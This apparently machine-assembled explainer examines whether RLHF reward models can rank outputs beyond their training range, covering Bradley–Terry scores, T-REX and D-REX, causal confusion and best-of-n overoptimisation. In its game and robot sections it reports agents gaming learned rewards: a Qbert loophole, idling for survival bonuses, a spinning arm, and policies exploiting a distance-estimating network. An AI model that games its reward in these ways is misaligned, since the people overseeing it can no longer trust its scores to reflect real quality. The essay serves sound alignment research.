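# Whether reward models can rank outputs better than any they were trained on

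## What does it mean to judge outputs better than the training data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for a good output but people can say which of two outputs is better. Engineers collect many such judgements and fit a neural network, the reward model, to them. They then train the policy, the system that produces the outputs, to get high scores from the reward model. The method first became popular on Atari games and simulated robots, then moved to language models and reached the public with ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it as one part of "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The other parts are imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF covers what no program can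 check, such as style and readers' subtler preferences.

If the method works, the policy eventually produces better outputs than the ones people compared at the start. The reward model then has to rank outputs that are better than any in its training data. Whether it can do this is hard to test, partly because of the nature of the scores.

### RLHF in four steps

In an early OpenAI project that shows the whole procedure, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020).

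1. Sample responses. For each post the team gathered summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the person who wrote the post, and some baseline systems.
2. Collect comparisons. Paid labellers looked at two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the labels carry a good deal of honest disagreement.
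3. Fit the reward model. The team took a language model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher number.
4. Optimise the policy. The policy writes a summary, receives its score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. A penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, a distance that researchers measure as KL divergence, in units called nats. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy close to the kind of output that the reward model learned from.

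A team can then return to step 1 with samples from the new policy, which is iterated RLHF.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with a reward model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the human summaries. Since the human summaries were among the responses that labellers had compared to train the reward model, the policy had clearly surpassed some of the training data. But this doesn't show that the reward model can rank outputs better than any it was trained on. A policy that consistently matched its predecessor's better outputs would also beat the average training response, while staying within the range of quality in the reward model's training data.

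### What a score means

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula from the statistics of ranking. Each response to a prompt has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and no difference would give 50%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. In the second case, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

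The predicted chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. Adding a constant to every score changes no predictions, and because labellers compare responses to one prompt at a time, the constant can be different for every prompt. A response that scores 8 on an essay question is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on a question about tax, and a score higher than any in the training data is not by itself a sign of a better output. Only the order of two responses to the same prompt and the size of the gap between them are meaningful. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) adds that a higher score means a response is more likely to be preferred by the raters who produced the data.

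*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likens the reward model's score to an Elo rating, which ranks chess players by their results against each other. A rating earned only against other club players predicts how a player will do in the club much better than it predicts how she will do against a grandmaster, or which of two grandmasters would win.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, if people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, training on unlimited data recovers the true preference probabilities for the kinds of pair in the data. The guarantee does not cover kinds of pair that nobody compared, where the model's accuracy depends on how the network generalises.

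### How optimisation leaves the training range

Suppose we had a measure of quality that we could treat as true, called the gold reward. The training range runs from the lowest to the highest gold reward among the responses the reward model was trained on. The score that the reward model learns to give is called the proxy reward.

Step 4 changes the policy's outputs, so the reward model has to score responses that differ from the ones labellers saw. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's outputs. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, attribute the gap to having very little feedback compared with the number of possible texts, so the network has to fill in the rest and will assign wrong values to some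 inputs it has never seen. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model will typically be inaccurate off its training distribution, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". *CARE* (2026) argues that engineers have to maintain accuracy among the current best responses throughout training, not just establish it beforehand.

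Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimisation when they trained a series of policies against one reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting policy. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so that higher scores went with worse summaries.

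That result does not directly show whether reward models can rank outputs that are better than their training data, because the summaries at the far end were bad. They fell outside the training distribution but were no better than the best summaries in it, and the reward model failed to recognise poor outputs of an unfamiliar kind. A reward model could fail in this way and still rank excellent summaries correctly, or it could recognise unfamiliar poor outputs but misrank excellent ones. Experiments that only track how a policy performs under optimisation do not separate these two abilities.

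### Crossing pairs and above-range pairs

A crossing pair has one response within the training range and one above it. An above-range pair has two responses above the range.

Suppose a reward model is trained on responses with gold rewards from 0 to 10. It is then given three new responses to the same prompt, with gold rewards of 6, 14 and 18, and scores them 6, 13 and 12. It ranks both crossing pairs (one response within the training range and one above it) correctly, since 13 and 12 are both higher than 6. But it ranks the only pair with both responses above the range the wrong way round. The model would score 100% on a test made only of crossing pairs, while steering a policy away from the best of the three responses.

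Crossing pairs are easier for two reasons. First, the gap between the two responses is usually larger, though it can be small if both sit near the top of the range. Pukdee and colleagues use the lemma that the order of two responses stays correct as long as the error in the estimated score difference is no larger than the true difference. The model can therefore be off by up to 12 points when comparing 6 with 18, but by only 4 when comparing 14 with 18. In their simulations, widening the gaps between responses while keeping the order the same raised accuracy most on the pairs that had been closest together. Second, a model can judge a crossing pair correctly by detecting the usual faults of mediocre work, since a response without them beats a response with them. This doesn't help when neither response has those faults.

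The training data contain very little information about which of two excellent responses is better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, generated 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses from the same policy and trained on 90% of them. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws, about 180 of the 90,000 training comparisons pair a response from the policy's best thousandth with a lower-ranked one, and the expected number that pair two responses from the best thousandth is 0.09. The reward model can therefore learn that a one-in-a-thousand response beats an ordinary one, but it most likely sees no examples of which of two such responses is better.

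The usual measure of a reward model's quality can hide mistakes in ranking top responses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of unseen comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score, with half credit for ties. If those comparisons come from the same source as the training data, they too contain almost no pairs of top responses, so a model could get every such pair wrong with no noticeable drop in accuracy. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this observation and treats telling "excellent responses from merely great ones" as a separate problem.

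Reward models can lose some accuracy, though not drastically, when their training comparisons do not cover the test. Pukdee and colleagues fitted simple reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one, UltraFeedback, which consists of general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82.2% accuracy. A model trained on SHP, whose comparisons covered the test pairs well by the researchers' measure, reached 78.4%, and two trained on mostly safety-related data reached 74.0% and 74.8%. However, the experiment changed the subject of the outputs rather than raising their quality, and the test labels came from another reward model.

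### Two different limits

The phrase "better than the training data" can refer to two limits: the quality of the responses that people compared, and the competence of the people who compared them. Grandmasters can rank beginners' chess games without error, so poor responses can have correct labels. When beginners rank grandmasters' games, the responses are good but the labels may be wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two problems and class both as fundamental. Reward models can generalise badly even from correctly labelled data, because many different scoring rules fit the same comparisons. People also cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well. In one study they cite, evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries despite having unlimited time.

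Video games make it easier to separate the accuracy of the rankings from the quality of the outputs being ranked. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained reward models on ranked recordings of half-trained agents playing Atari games. The rankings came from the true game score, so they were accurate even though the play was poor. Policies trained on the resulting rewards beat the best recording in seven of eight games. They then replaced the true rankings with the votes of online workers, which were right between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. The policies still outperformed the recordings in five of the eight games.

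This is encouraging when judges are careless, but it is weaker evidence about incompetent ones. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, whereas the errors that Casper and colleagues worry about are systematic. If no evaluator notices a certain kind of false statement, the labels will consistently favour fluent falsehoods, and more labels will only reinforce the error. New comparisons of better outputs can raise the training range, but they don't help a judge who cannot tell which of those outputs is right.

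### Ways of being better

Researchers have used at least five sorts of output as "better than the training data", and they pose different problems.

The easiest outputs of this kind to obtain are the rare best samples from the same policy that produced the training data. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, which may not be the best one. The truly best of 16 independent samples will on average beat about 94% of what the policy produces. Such outputs are at the upper edge of the training range and seldom far beyond it. Their ordinary style keeps the test simple.

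An optimised policy's outputs can go much further, since training changes what the policy is likely to produce, and they are the outputs that matter in practice. But as test material they have been selected for high scores, whether or not the reward model was right to give those scores. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from their optimised policies with one another, the reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time, which is above chance, while ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap, had dropped to about 50%. However, the team had been adding samples from its current policies to the training data, so it is unclear how many of those summaries were better than any in that data.

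A stronger model can supply excellent responses cheaply. These responses are off-policy, meaning that the policy being trained did not write them. Zhang and colleagues, who were training a small open model, used responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as their "great" examples and responses from the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as their "good" ones. They warn that a reward model trained directly on such examples may learn the stronger model's superficial habits instead of what makes its answers good.

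Expert human work is the traditional gold standard, but we need to check whether it is better than the outputs in the training data. In the Reddit project, labellers gave the top mark to 45% of the summaries by the larger trained policy and only 23% of the human-written ones. The human writers were Reddit users summarising their own posts, not experts, but the result shows that knowing a person wrote a summary isn't enough to establish its quality.

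Correct answers to harder problems are a different case because the prompt changes. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes a prompt shift, in which the test prompts come from a different distribution, from a response shift, in which the prompts stay the same and the responses change. Scores can't be meaningfully compared across prompts, so it would mean nothing for a correct proof of a hard theorem to outscore the answer to an easy sum. The test has to compare two answers to the same hard problem and check whether the model still prefers the correct one. An answer key can often settle which answer is correct, but the competence of the original judges matters more here, since they are likely to have made their mistakes on hard problems.

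### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a gold reward that is independent of the reward model, and in ordinary use there is none. Casper and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to train a policy on the reward model and ask people whether they like the results. Because people's approval was also the training signal, whatever fooled them in training can fool them again in the evaluation. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and had it label all the training pairs for smaller reward models. This gives a true score for every output with little effort. However, the gold model and the smaller models are all GPT-3-style networks, and above the training range they may resemble each other more than any of them resembles a person. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes the grading criteria and also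 judges the final policy. This removes any disagreement between training and evaluation, as they intended, but a blind spot in GPT-4.1 would go unnoticed in both.

We can only tell whether a test output is better than the training data if we know how good the best training output was. Brown and colleagues controlled this by training their reward model on only the worst recordings of a simulated robot. For a reward model trained on a mixture of public datasets, few people could say how good the best training response was.

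The test also needs above-range pairs, for the reasons already given.

Finally, the two outputs in each pair must match in surface features such as length and formatting. Otherwise a model may do well on the test by favouring longer answers, since better answers tend to be longer. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time overall, but only 62.6% of the time when the edit made the summary shorter, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators.

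The available evidence meets these conditions unevenly:

| Kind of evidence | Independent gold reward | Known training range | Above-range pairs | Surface features equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games with a true score | Yes | Yes | Yes, from recordings better than any in training | Partly: the on-screen score was masked, but games differ in length |
| Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against a gold model | Yes, but the gold reward is itself a network | Roughly: samples of the starting policy | Only through averages | Seldom |
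| Benchmarks of strong responses | Varies with who or what made the labels | Usually not | Some | In some benchmarks |
| Retraining on fresh comparisons | Usually the same sort of judge as before | Yes, round by round | Yes, if both responses come from the new policy | Seldom |
| Training on easy problems or weak judges' labels | Yes, where an answer key exists | By difficulty, not quality | Right against wrong answers to harder problems | Seldom |

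Games come closest to a fair test of whether a reward model can rank outputs that are better than any it was trained on, because a game has one true score and a policy that improves on it. But games are also the setting least like the one in which people now use reward models. An essay, for example, can be good in many ways, and the qualities that distinguish the best essays may not appear in any of the training comparisons.

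## Why could a learned score hold beyond the responses it was trained on?

Suppose that substance is the only thing that makes an answer good, and that a judge can measure it in points. We train a reward model on four answers to one question. The answers, written as (points, words), are (1, 100), (2, 200), (3, 300) and (4, 400). The judge compares all six pairs and always picks the answer with more substance.

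A score that only counts words ranks all six pairs correctly. It also ranks a crossing pair, (7, 500) and (4, 400), correctly because the better answer is longer. But in the above-range pair (7, 500) and (6, 900), it picks the 900-word answer, which is worse.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum, with weight a per point of substance and weight b per 100 words. In every training pair, the better answer leads by as many points of substance as hundreds of words, so the six comparisons require only that a + b be greater than zero. A score based on word count alone meets this condition, and so does one based on substance alone. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally, because every comparison has the same effect on each. With a = b = 1, the score is 12 for (7, 500) and 15 for (6, 900), so it still wrongly ranks the answer with less substance higher.

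One comparison in which a shorter answer wins would help, while more comparisons among these four answers would not. If (3, 200) beats (2, 500), then 3a + 2b > 2a + 5b, so a > 3b, which means a point of substance has to count for more than 300 words. This rules out counting only words or weighting the two equally. But a = 3.5 and b = 1 fit all seven comparisons and still give the worse of the two excellent answers, (6, 900), a score of 30 and the better one, (7, 500), a score of 29.5. Any ratio of a to b between 3 and 4 produces the same mistake, because the worse answer has 400 extra words to make up for its missing point, and no training comparison tested a point against more than 300 extra words.

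So a learned score extrapolates when the features that explain the training rankings are the ones that make outputs better, and the training comparisons separate those features from whatever usually accompanies them. The example simplifies the problem in two ways. It assumes that an extra point of substance is worth as much at 7 as at 2, which a neural network may not learn. It also assumes that the best answers are good in the same way as the ordinary ones. If the best answers also gave evidence for their claims, and none of the four training answers did, the comparisons would not constrain the weight on evidence at all.

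### Margins and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues state the separation requirement in a general form for Bradley–Terry training. They find that accuracy depends on the margin, which is the true gap in score between the two responses in a test pair, and on connectivity, which measures how tightly the training comparisons constrain the scores of the test responses.

Connectivity is the lowest value of a ratio over all pairs of scoring rules that the network could learn. The numerator is the average squared difference between the score gaps that the two rules assign to the training pairs. The denominator is the variance, across the test responses to a prompt, of the difference between the two rules' scores. A value near zero means that some two rules agree about the training comparisons but disagree about the test responses.

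In the worked example, counting words and rating substance give the same score gaps on the six original pairs but disagree about (7, 500) and (6, 900), so connectivity to those two test answers is zero. Adding the comparison in which (3, 200) beats (2, 500) raises it to about 0.36.

The bound on accuracy that Pukdee and colleagues prove has this shape:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D·C / (k²·λ)

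Here λ is the connectivity, D is a constant, and C grows with the network's flexibility and shrinks with the number of comparisons. The bound holds with high probability for every positive k, so we can choose the k that makes it strongest. It assumes that the data fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the network can represent the true scores.

Both terms of the bound are unfavorable for above-range pairs. Their true gaps tend to be small, so a large k leaves few of them in the first term, and a small k makes the second larger. Their connectivity to the training data is also likely to be low. The rankings could still be right, because the bound covers the worst case. Low connectivity means only that some possible true scoring rule would be hard to learn, and people's actual rule may be a different one.

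Simulations with a known true score support this. Pukdee and colleagues varied the losing responses from very poor to almost as good as the winners, and both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. When they chose losing responses to maximize connectivity, accuracy improved where the gaps in true score were wide and connectivity was the obstacle, but not where the gaps were narrow. Choosing comparisons cleverly may therefore not fix the ranking of top responses.

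The test on public preference datasets, whose accuracy figures appeared earlier, used a single linear layer on top of the frozen internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. It also yielded a margin and a connectivity for each dataset:

| Training data | Margin of the learned scores | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
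| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but higher accuracy than both safety-heavy datasets, which connectivity could explain. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and its accuracy is higher still. Margins and connectivity together plausibly explain these results, but they don't explain why PKU-SafeRLHF is no less accurate than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity and slightly smaller margins. Four datasets are too few to test a theory with two variables. The margins in the table also come from the learned scores, because the true margins are unknown.

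### T-REX: learning from ranked failures

The clearest case of a learned score that kept working above its training range comes from games and simulated robots. The Atari results described earlier came from Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), a method by Brown and colleagues. Earlier methods for learning a reward from recordings chose one that made the recorded behaviour seem close to optimal, which ties the result to the skill of whoever made the recordings. T-REX instead learns a reward that explains why some recordings are better than others.

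The method starts from a few recordings of poor play, ranked by quality. For each Atari game the team had twelve, taken at successive early stages of an agent's training, which make only 66 pairs. To get more training data, they cut the recordings into snippets of 50 to 100 frames and labelled a snippet from a higher-ranked recording as better than a snippet from a lower-ranked one. That label is sometimes wrong, but for most of the games it gave them 6,000 training pairs.

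A network takes four consecutive frames and outputs a reward for that moment. A snippet's score is the sum of its rewards, and the team fitted these scores to the labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

In the last step, a new agent plays 50 million frames of the game and receives the learned reward instead of the game's points. Nobody provides any more rankings, and the agent never sees the true score while it learns.

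Brown and colleagues measured the new agent's actual game score. They also ran the learned reward over recordings much better than any in the training set and plotted the predicted totals against the true ones. The second check matters more for above-range pairs because it directly compares good play with better play.

| Game | Best training recording | Agent trained on the learned reward | Predicted totals followed true totals above the training range |
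|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Yes |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Yes |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | Poorly |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Poorly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Poorly |

The agents' scores are the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. The five games at the top are still strong evidence, because their plots extend far past the best recording and the predictions stay accurate there. In Space Invaders, the network gave its highest reward to a screen with every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, a kind of screen that appeared in no training recording.

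A high score in Qbert didn't mean that the learned reward was good. The agent earned forty times as many points as the best recording, the method's greatest success by that measure, even though the reward's predictions above the training range were poor. It did so by stumbling on a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

T-REX failed in different ways on Pong and Hero. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a decisive win or loss. In Hero, the player must find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, fighting enemies and rescuing people. The agent never scored, though the best recording had earned more than 13,000 points. When trained on recordings of human novices, T-REX far surpassed the best novice in Qbert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but fell well short in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, combine mazes with competing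 objectives.

In the robot tasks, the goal was to move a simulated body forward as fast as possible without falling. Hopper, a one-legged robot, gave the best result. Its reward model was trained on only the nine worst recordings, the best of which covered a distance of 3.7. A policy trained on the learned reward covered 15.1, and one trained on the true reward covered 15.9. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, improved from 12.5 to 46.9, still far from the 199 reached with the true reward. With Ant, a four-legged robot, the new policy covered only 7.3 in one setting, compared with 54.6 for the best recording, and there the learned reward tracked the true one less closely.

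The nine worst HalfCheetah recordings showed a robot crawling, and the policy trained on them crawled faster. Only better recordings, in which the robot had begun to stay upright, produced a policy close to the best possible one. The reward had captured "further forward is better", which was enough for the policy to surpass the recordings but not to find a better way to move.

Something similar may explain the Atari successes. The network scores a recording by adding up its scores for each moment, so a much better recording can consist largely of moments that the network has already learned to judge. A Breakout game that scores 221 points contains many more broken bricks than one that scores 32, and a broken brick looks much the same in both. It also helped that, when the team paired snippets, the one from the better game never started earlier than the one from the worse game. This pushes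 the network towards rewards that rise as a game progresses, and in most of these games playing better mostly means getting further.

### D-REX: rankings without a judge

T-REX needs someone to rank the recordings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) removed that requirement in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy a few recordings, then deliberately makes the copy worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. Play with 25% random actions is usually worse than play with 2%, and play with 75% is worse again, so D-REX ranks the new recordings by how much noise was added. For each Atari game, the team generated 100 ranked recordings from ten original ones and passed them to T-REX.

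The reasoning is that features that become rarer as noise increases are probably good, and features that become more common are probably bad. A feature that appears equally often at every noise level probably doesn't matter. The learned reward then extends the trend from random play, through clumsy play, to the original recordings and beyond them. On eight of nine tasks, the best of three runs beat the best recording, though the Qbert result again came from a loophole. The exception was Pong, where the score fell from 14 to −9.5.

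The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which a policy trained on a learned reward is certain to beat the average recording:

(best possible return − average return of the recordings) > e + 2·m / (1 − γ)

A return is the total reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. The term e measures how much the new policy's behavior differs from the best possible policy's in the features that the reward depends on, and m is the learned reward's largest error in any situation. With γ = 0.99 and m = 0.01, the error adds 2 to the right-hand side, so the guarantee applies only if the recordings fall short of the best possible return by more than 2.

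This makes the training data easiest to surpass when they are bad. As recordings approach the best possible performance, the left-hand side shrinks and the learned reward has to be more accurate. The error m also covers all situations, including ones that appear in no recording, so accuracy on the training data cannot establish it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires knowing the true reward. It guarantees an improvement only over the average recording, not the best one.

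Brown and colleagues also argue that rankings narrow down the possible rewards very quickly. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out every set of weights that would have ranked the pair the other way. When the comparisons are like random cuts through the space of weights, each one removes about half of what is left, so ten remove about 99.9%. In the worked example, six random cuts would have left about 1/64 of the possible weights, but the six original comparisons all make the same cut, so they left half.

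This problem arose in the D-REX experiments, with survival time in place of word count. At first the learned reward often gave a small bonus merely for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it indefinitely. The team solved this by adding a few long recordings in which the player does nothing and ranking them last. These recordings work like the comparison in which (3, 200) beats (2, 500).

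The team also trained agents on a reward of +1 for every moment survived, which is like scoring a response by its word count. These agents beat the best recording in Beam Rider, Breakout and Qbert, but scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where a player can survive by doing nothing. D-REX did better than the survival bonus on every game except Pong, so its rewards reflected more than length of play. But the survival bonus results also mean that beating the best recording is fairly easy in some games.

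### When the reward follows the wrong feature

In the video game CoinRun, players collect a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the game to illustrate how an agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin, because the training data fit both goals. Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that accompanies the cause of success instead of on the cause itself.

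In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked systematically for both problems in rewards learned from comparisons. Their simulated robots had three tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated recordings by mixing random actions into an expert policy, labelled 52,326 pairs for each task according to the true reward, and trained a network on them. These conditions were favourable, since the labels contained no mistakes and the network received all the information that the true reward depends on.

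| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on unseen pairs | Success of a policy trained on the learned reward | Success of a policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward ranked more than nine in ten ordinary pairs correctly, but it scored the failed policies trained on it above the successful ones, which was the most important comparison. The fault therefore didn't lie in the reinforcement learning.

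In nearly all of the feeding robot's recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving forward also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward tracked forward position and kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth, so the trained policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. A correct reward would have started to fall at the mouth, but the training comparisons included too few recordings from beyond that point to teach this.

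In Reacher, the trained arm folded up and spun very fast. High reward was slightly correlated with high speed in the training data, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning made the arm move far faster than anything in the recordings, so even that small weight dominated the score. The same can happen in the worked example. With a = 10 and b = 1, the score looks safe and correctly ranks (7, 500) above (6, 900). But it gives 110 to an answer with one point of substance and 10,000 words, and only 75 to (7, 500). A slightly wrong weight does little harm among ordinary responses, but it can do a lot once a policy can increase the feature without limit.

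Tien and colleagues then removed features that had no bearing on the true reward. This helped greatly in Reacher, where performance fell almost in proportion to the number of such features left in. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was a distorted version of the right one. More data raised the feeding policy's success from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326, but success at itch scratching stayed near zero. The true reward for itch scratching requires contact, a new contact point and limited force all at once. The network had the information for each condition but did not learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the team added a single input indicating whether a scratch had taken place.

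They also found that when simulated judges made occasional mistakes, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high but the resulting policies became much worse, and adding more of this noisy data sometimes made them worse still. This is at odds with the T-REX result on Hopper, where the method tolerated wrong labels on up to about 15% of pairs. It also casts doubt on the idea that scattered mistakes simply cancel out. They may cancel out when one simple feature explains the rankings, but do harm when several correlated features could explain them.

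Tien and colleagues give a similar reason why their experiments failed where earlier ones succeeded. When they repeated their experiment on HalfCheetah with 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward gave an expert policy about the same score as the policy trained on that reward. With 52,326 comparisons, it correctly scored the expert higher. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input, so extrapolating from speed beyond the training range is correct.

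Their failures are not, strictly, failures to rank outputs better than the training data, because the recordings included the expert playing without any random actions, which was already close to the best possible performance. The spinning arm was an unfamiliar kind of bad behaviour, much like the poor summaries that scored highly with the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues. Misjudging unfamiliar bad outputs and failing to rank outputs better than the training data both arise when the training comparisons fit several explanations. Which problem a team meets depends on which kind of output the optimised policy produces.

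### From games to text

For text, as for games, the training comparisons must separate quality from the features that tend to accompany it. Length can accompany quality in answers as survival time does in games, and measurements show that many language reward models favour longer answers. In both settings, high accuracy on unseen pairs can be misleading. A reward model can rank 97% of unseen pairs correctly and still score a useless policy above a good one, and Tien and colleagues found cases in which a model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse results than one with 98.5%.

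When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the learned reward's inputs in the feeding task, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. Similarly, a reward model that scores a summary without access to the facts can reward signs of accuracy, and a policy can learn to produce those signs even when the summary is inaccurate.

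T-REX's successes in games are harder to transfer to language. In the games where it worked, better play was mostly more of the same play, so a score that adds up moments can keep rising with quality well beyond the training examples. A better essay is not usually a longer series of the sentences that made a weaker one passable, and a proof with one invalid step is worth little however good the other steps are. Reward models for language normally give one score to a whole response, so they lack the additive structure that probably helped in Breakout. Good writing more closely resembles games like Hero and Ms Pacman, where T-REX failed, because it also requires weighing several objectives against one another.

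Reward models for language have an advantage over these networks because they start from a network already trained on a great deal of text. The networks in the game and robot experiments had no such pretraining. They learned from pixels or a few dozen measurements, and one of them could not build the concept of a scratch from its parts. Pukdee and colleagues reached 82% accuracy with one linear layer on frozen representations, so those representations already contained much of what distinguishes preferred answers in ordinary comparisons. If they also contain the features that distinguish excellent answers, training on comparisons only has to select those features. But a richer set of features also includes more that merely correlate with quality, which the reward model may rely on instead, and extra features of that kind caused the failure in Reacher.

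A language model is also easier than a robot policy to keep near its starting point. Tien and colleagues tried penalising their robots for leaving the training distribution, but the policies did even worse because they learned to exploit the separate network that estimated the distance. A language model assigns a probability to every text it writes, so engineers can compute its distance from the starting model directly, without a second network. Penalising that distance limits how far the model can push a misleading feature such as length, but also how far it can move towards answers better than those it began with.

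## What happens when best-of-n sampling searches for higher scores?

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n responses without changing the policy that writes them. Raising n only selects rarer, higher-scoring responses from the same policy, so any change in the average quality of the chosen response comes from how the reward model ranks responses. After reinforcement learning, by contrast, a bad result could also come from unstable training. Stiennon and colleagues note that best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching their scale does not change which response is chosen.

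With a perfect reward model, a larger n would give a better response on average. A learned reward model overrates some responses, and a larger set of samples contains more of those as well as more good ones. Whether quality keeps rising with n depends on which kind gets the top score.

### How far best-of-n moves a policy

Always answering with the best of n is itself a policy, and its KL divergence from the original one has an exact formula (using natural logarithms):

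KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy, let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. For one random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·u^(n−1), which is highest near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n responses, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula assumes that no two responses have the same score.

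The result is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. It depends only on n, so researchers can put every reward model on the same horizontal axis. It also grows slowly, since going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 takes sixty times as much computing but adds only about 4 nats.

### A curve that rises and falls

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward changes along this axis. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model came from InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The labels always favored the response with the higher gold score, so they contained no random mistakes. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and used them to pick responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance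 of 1, so a gold gain of 1 means one standard deviation.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold gain from best-of-n follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains erode. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

The table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to illustrate the shape of the curve. The last column gives the gain from a perfect reward model if gold scores follow a normal distribution.

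| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain under the law | Gain with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 4.3 |

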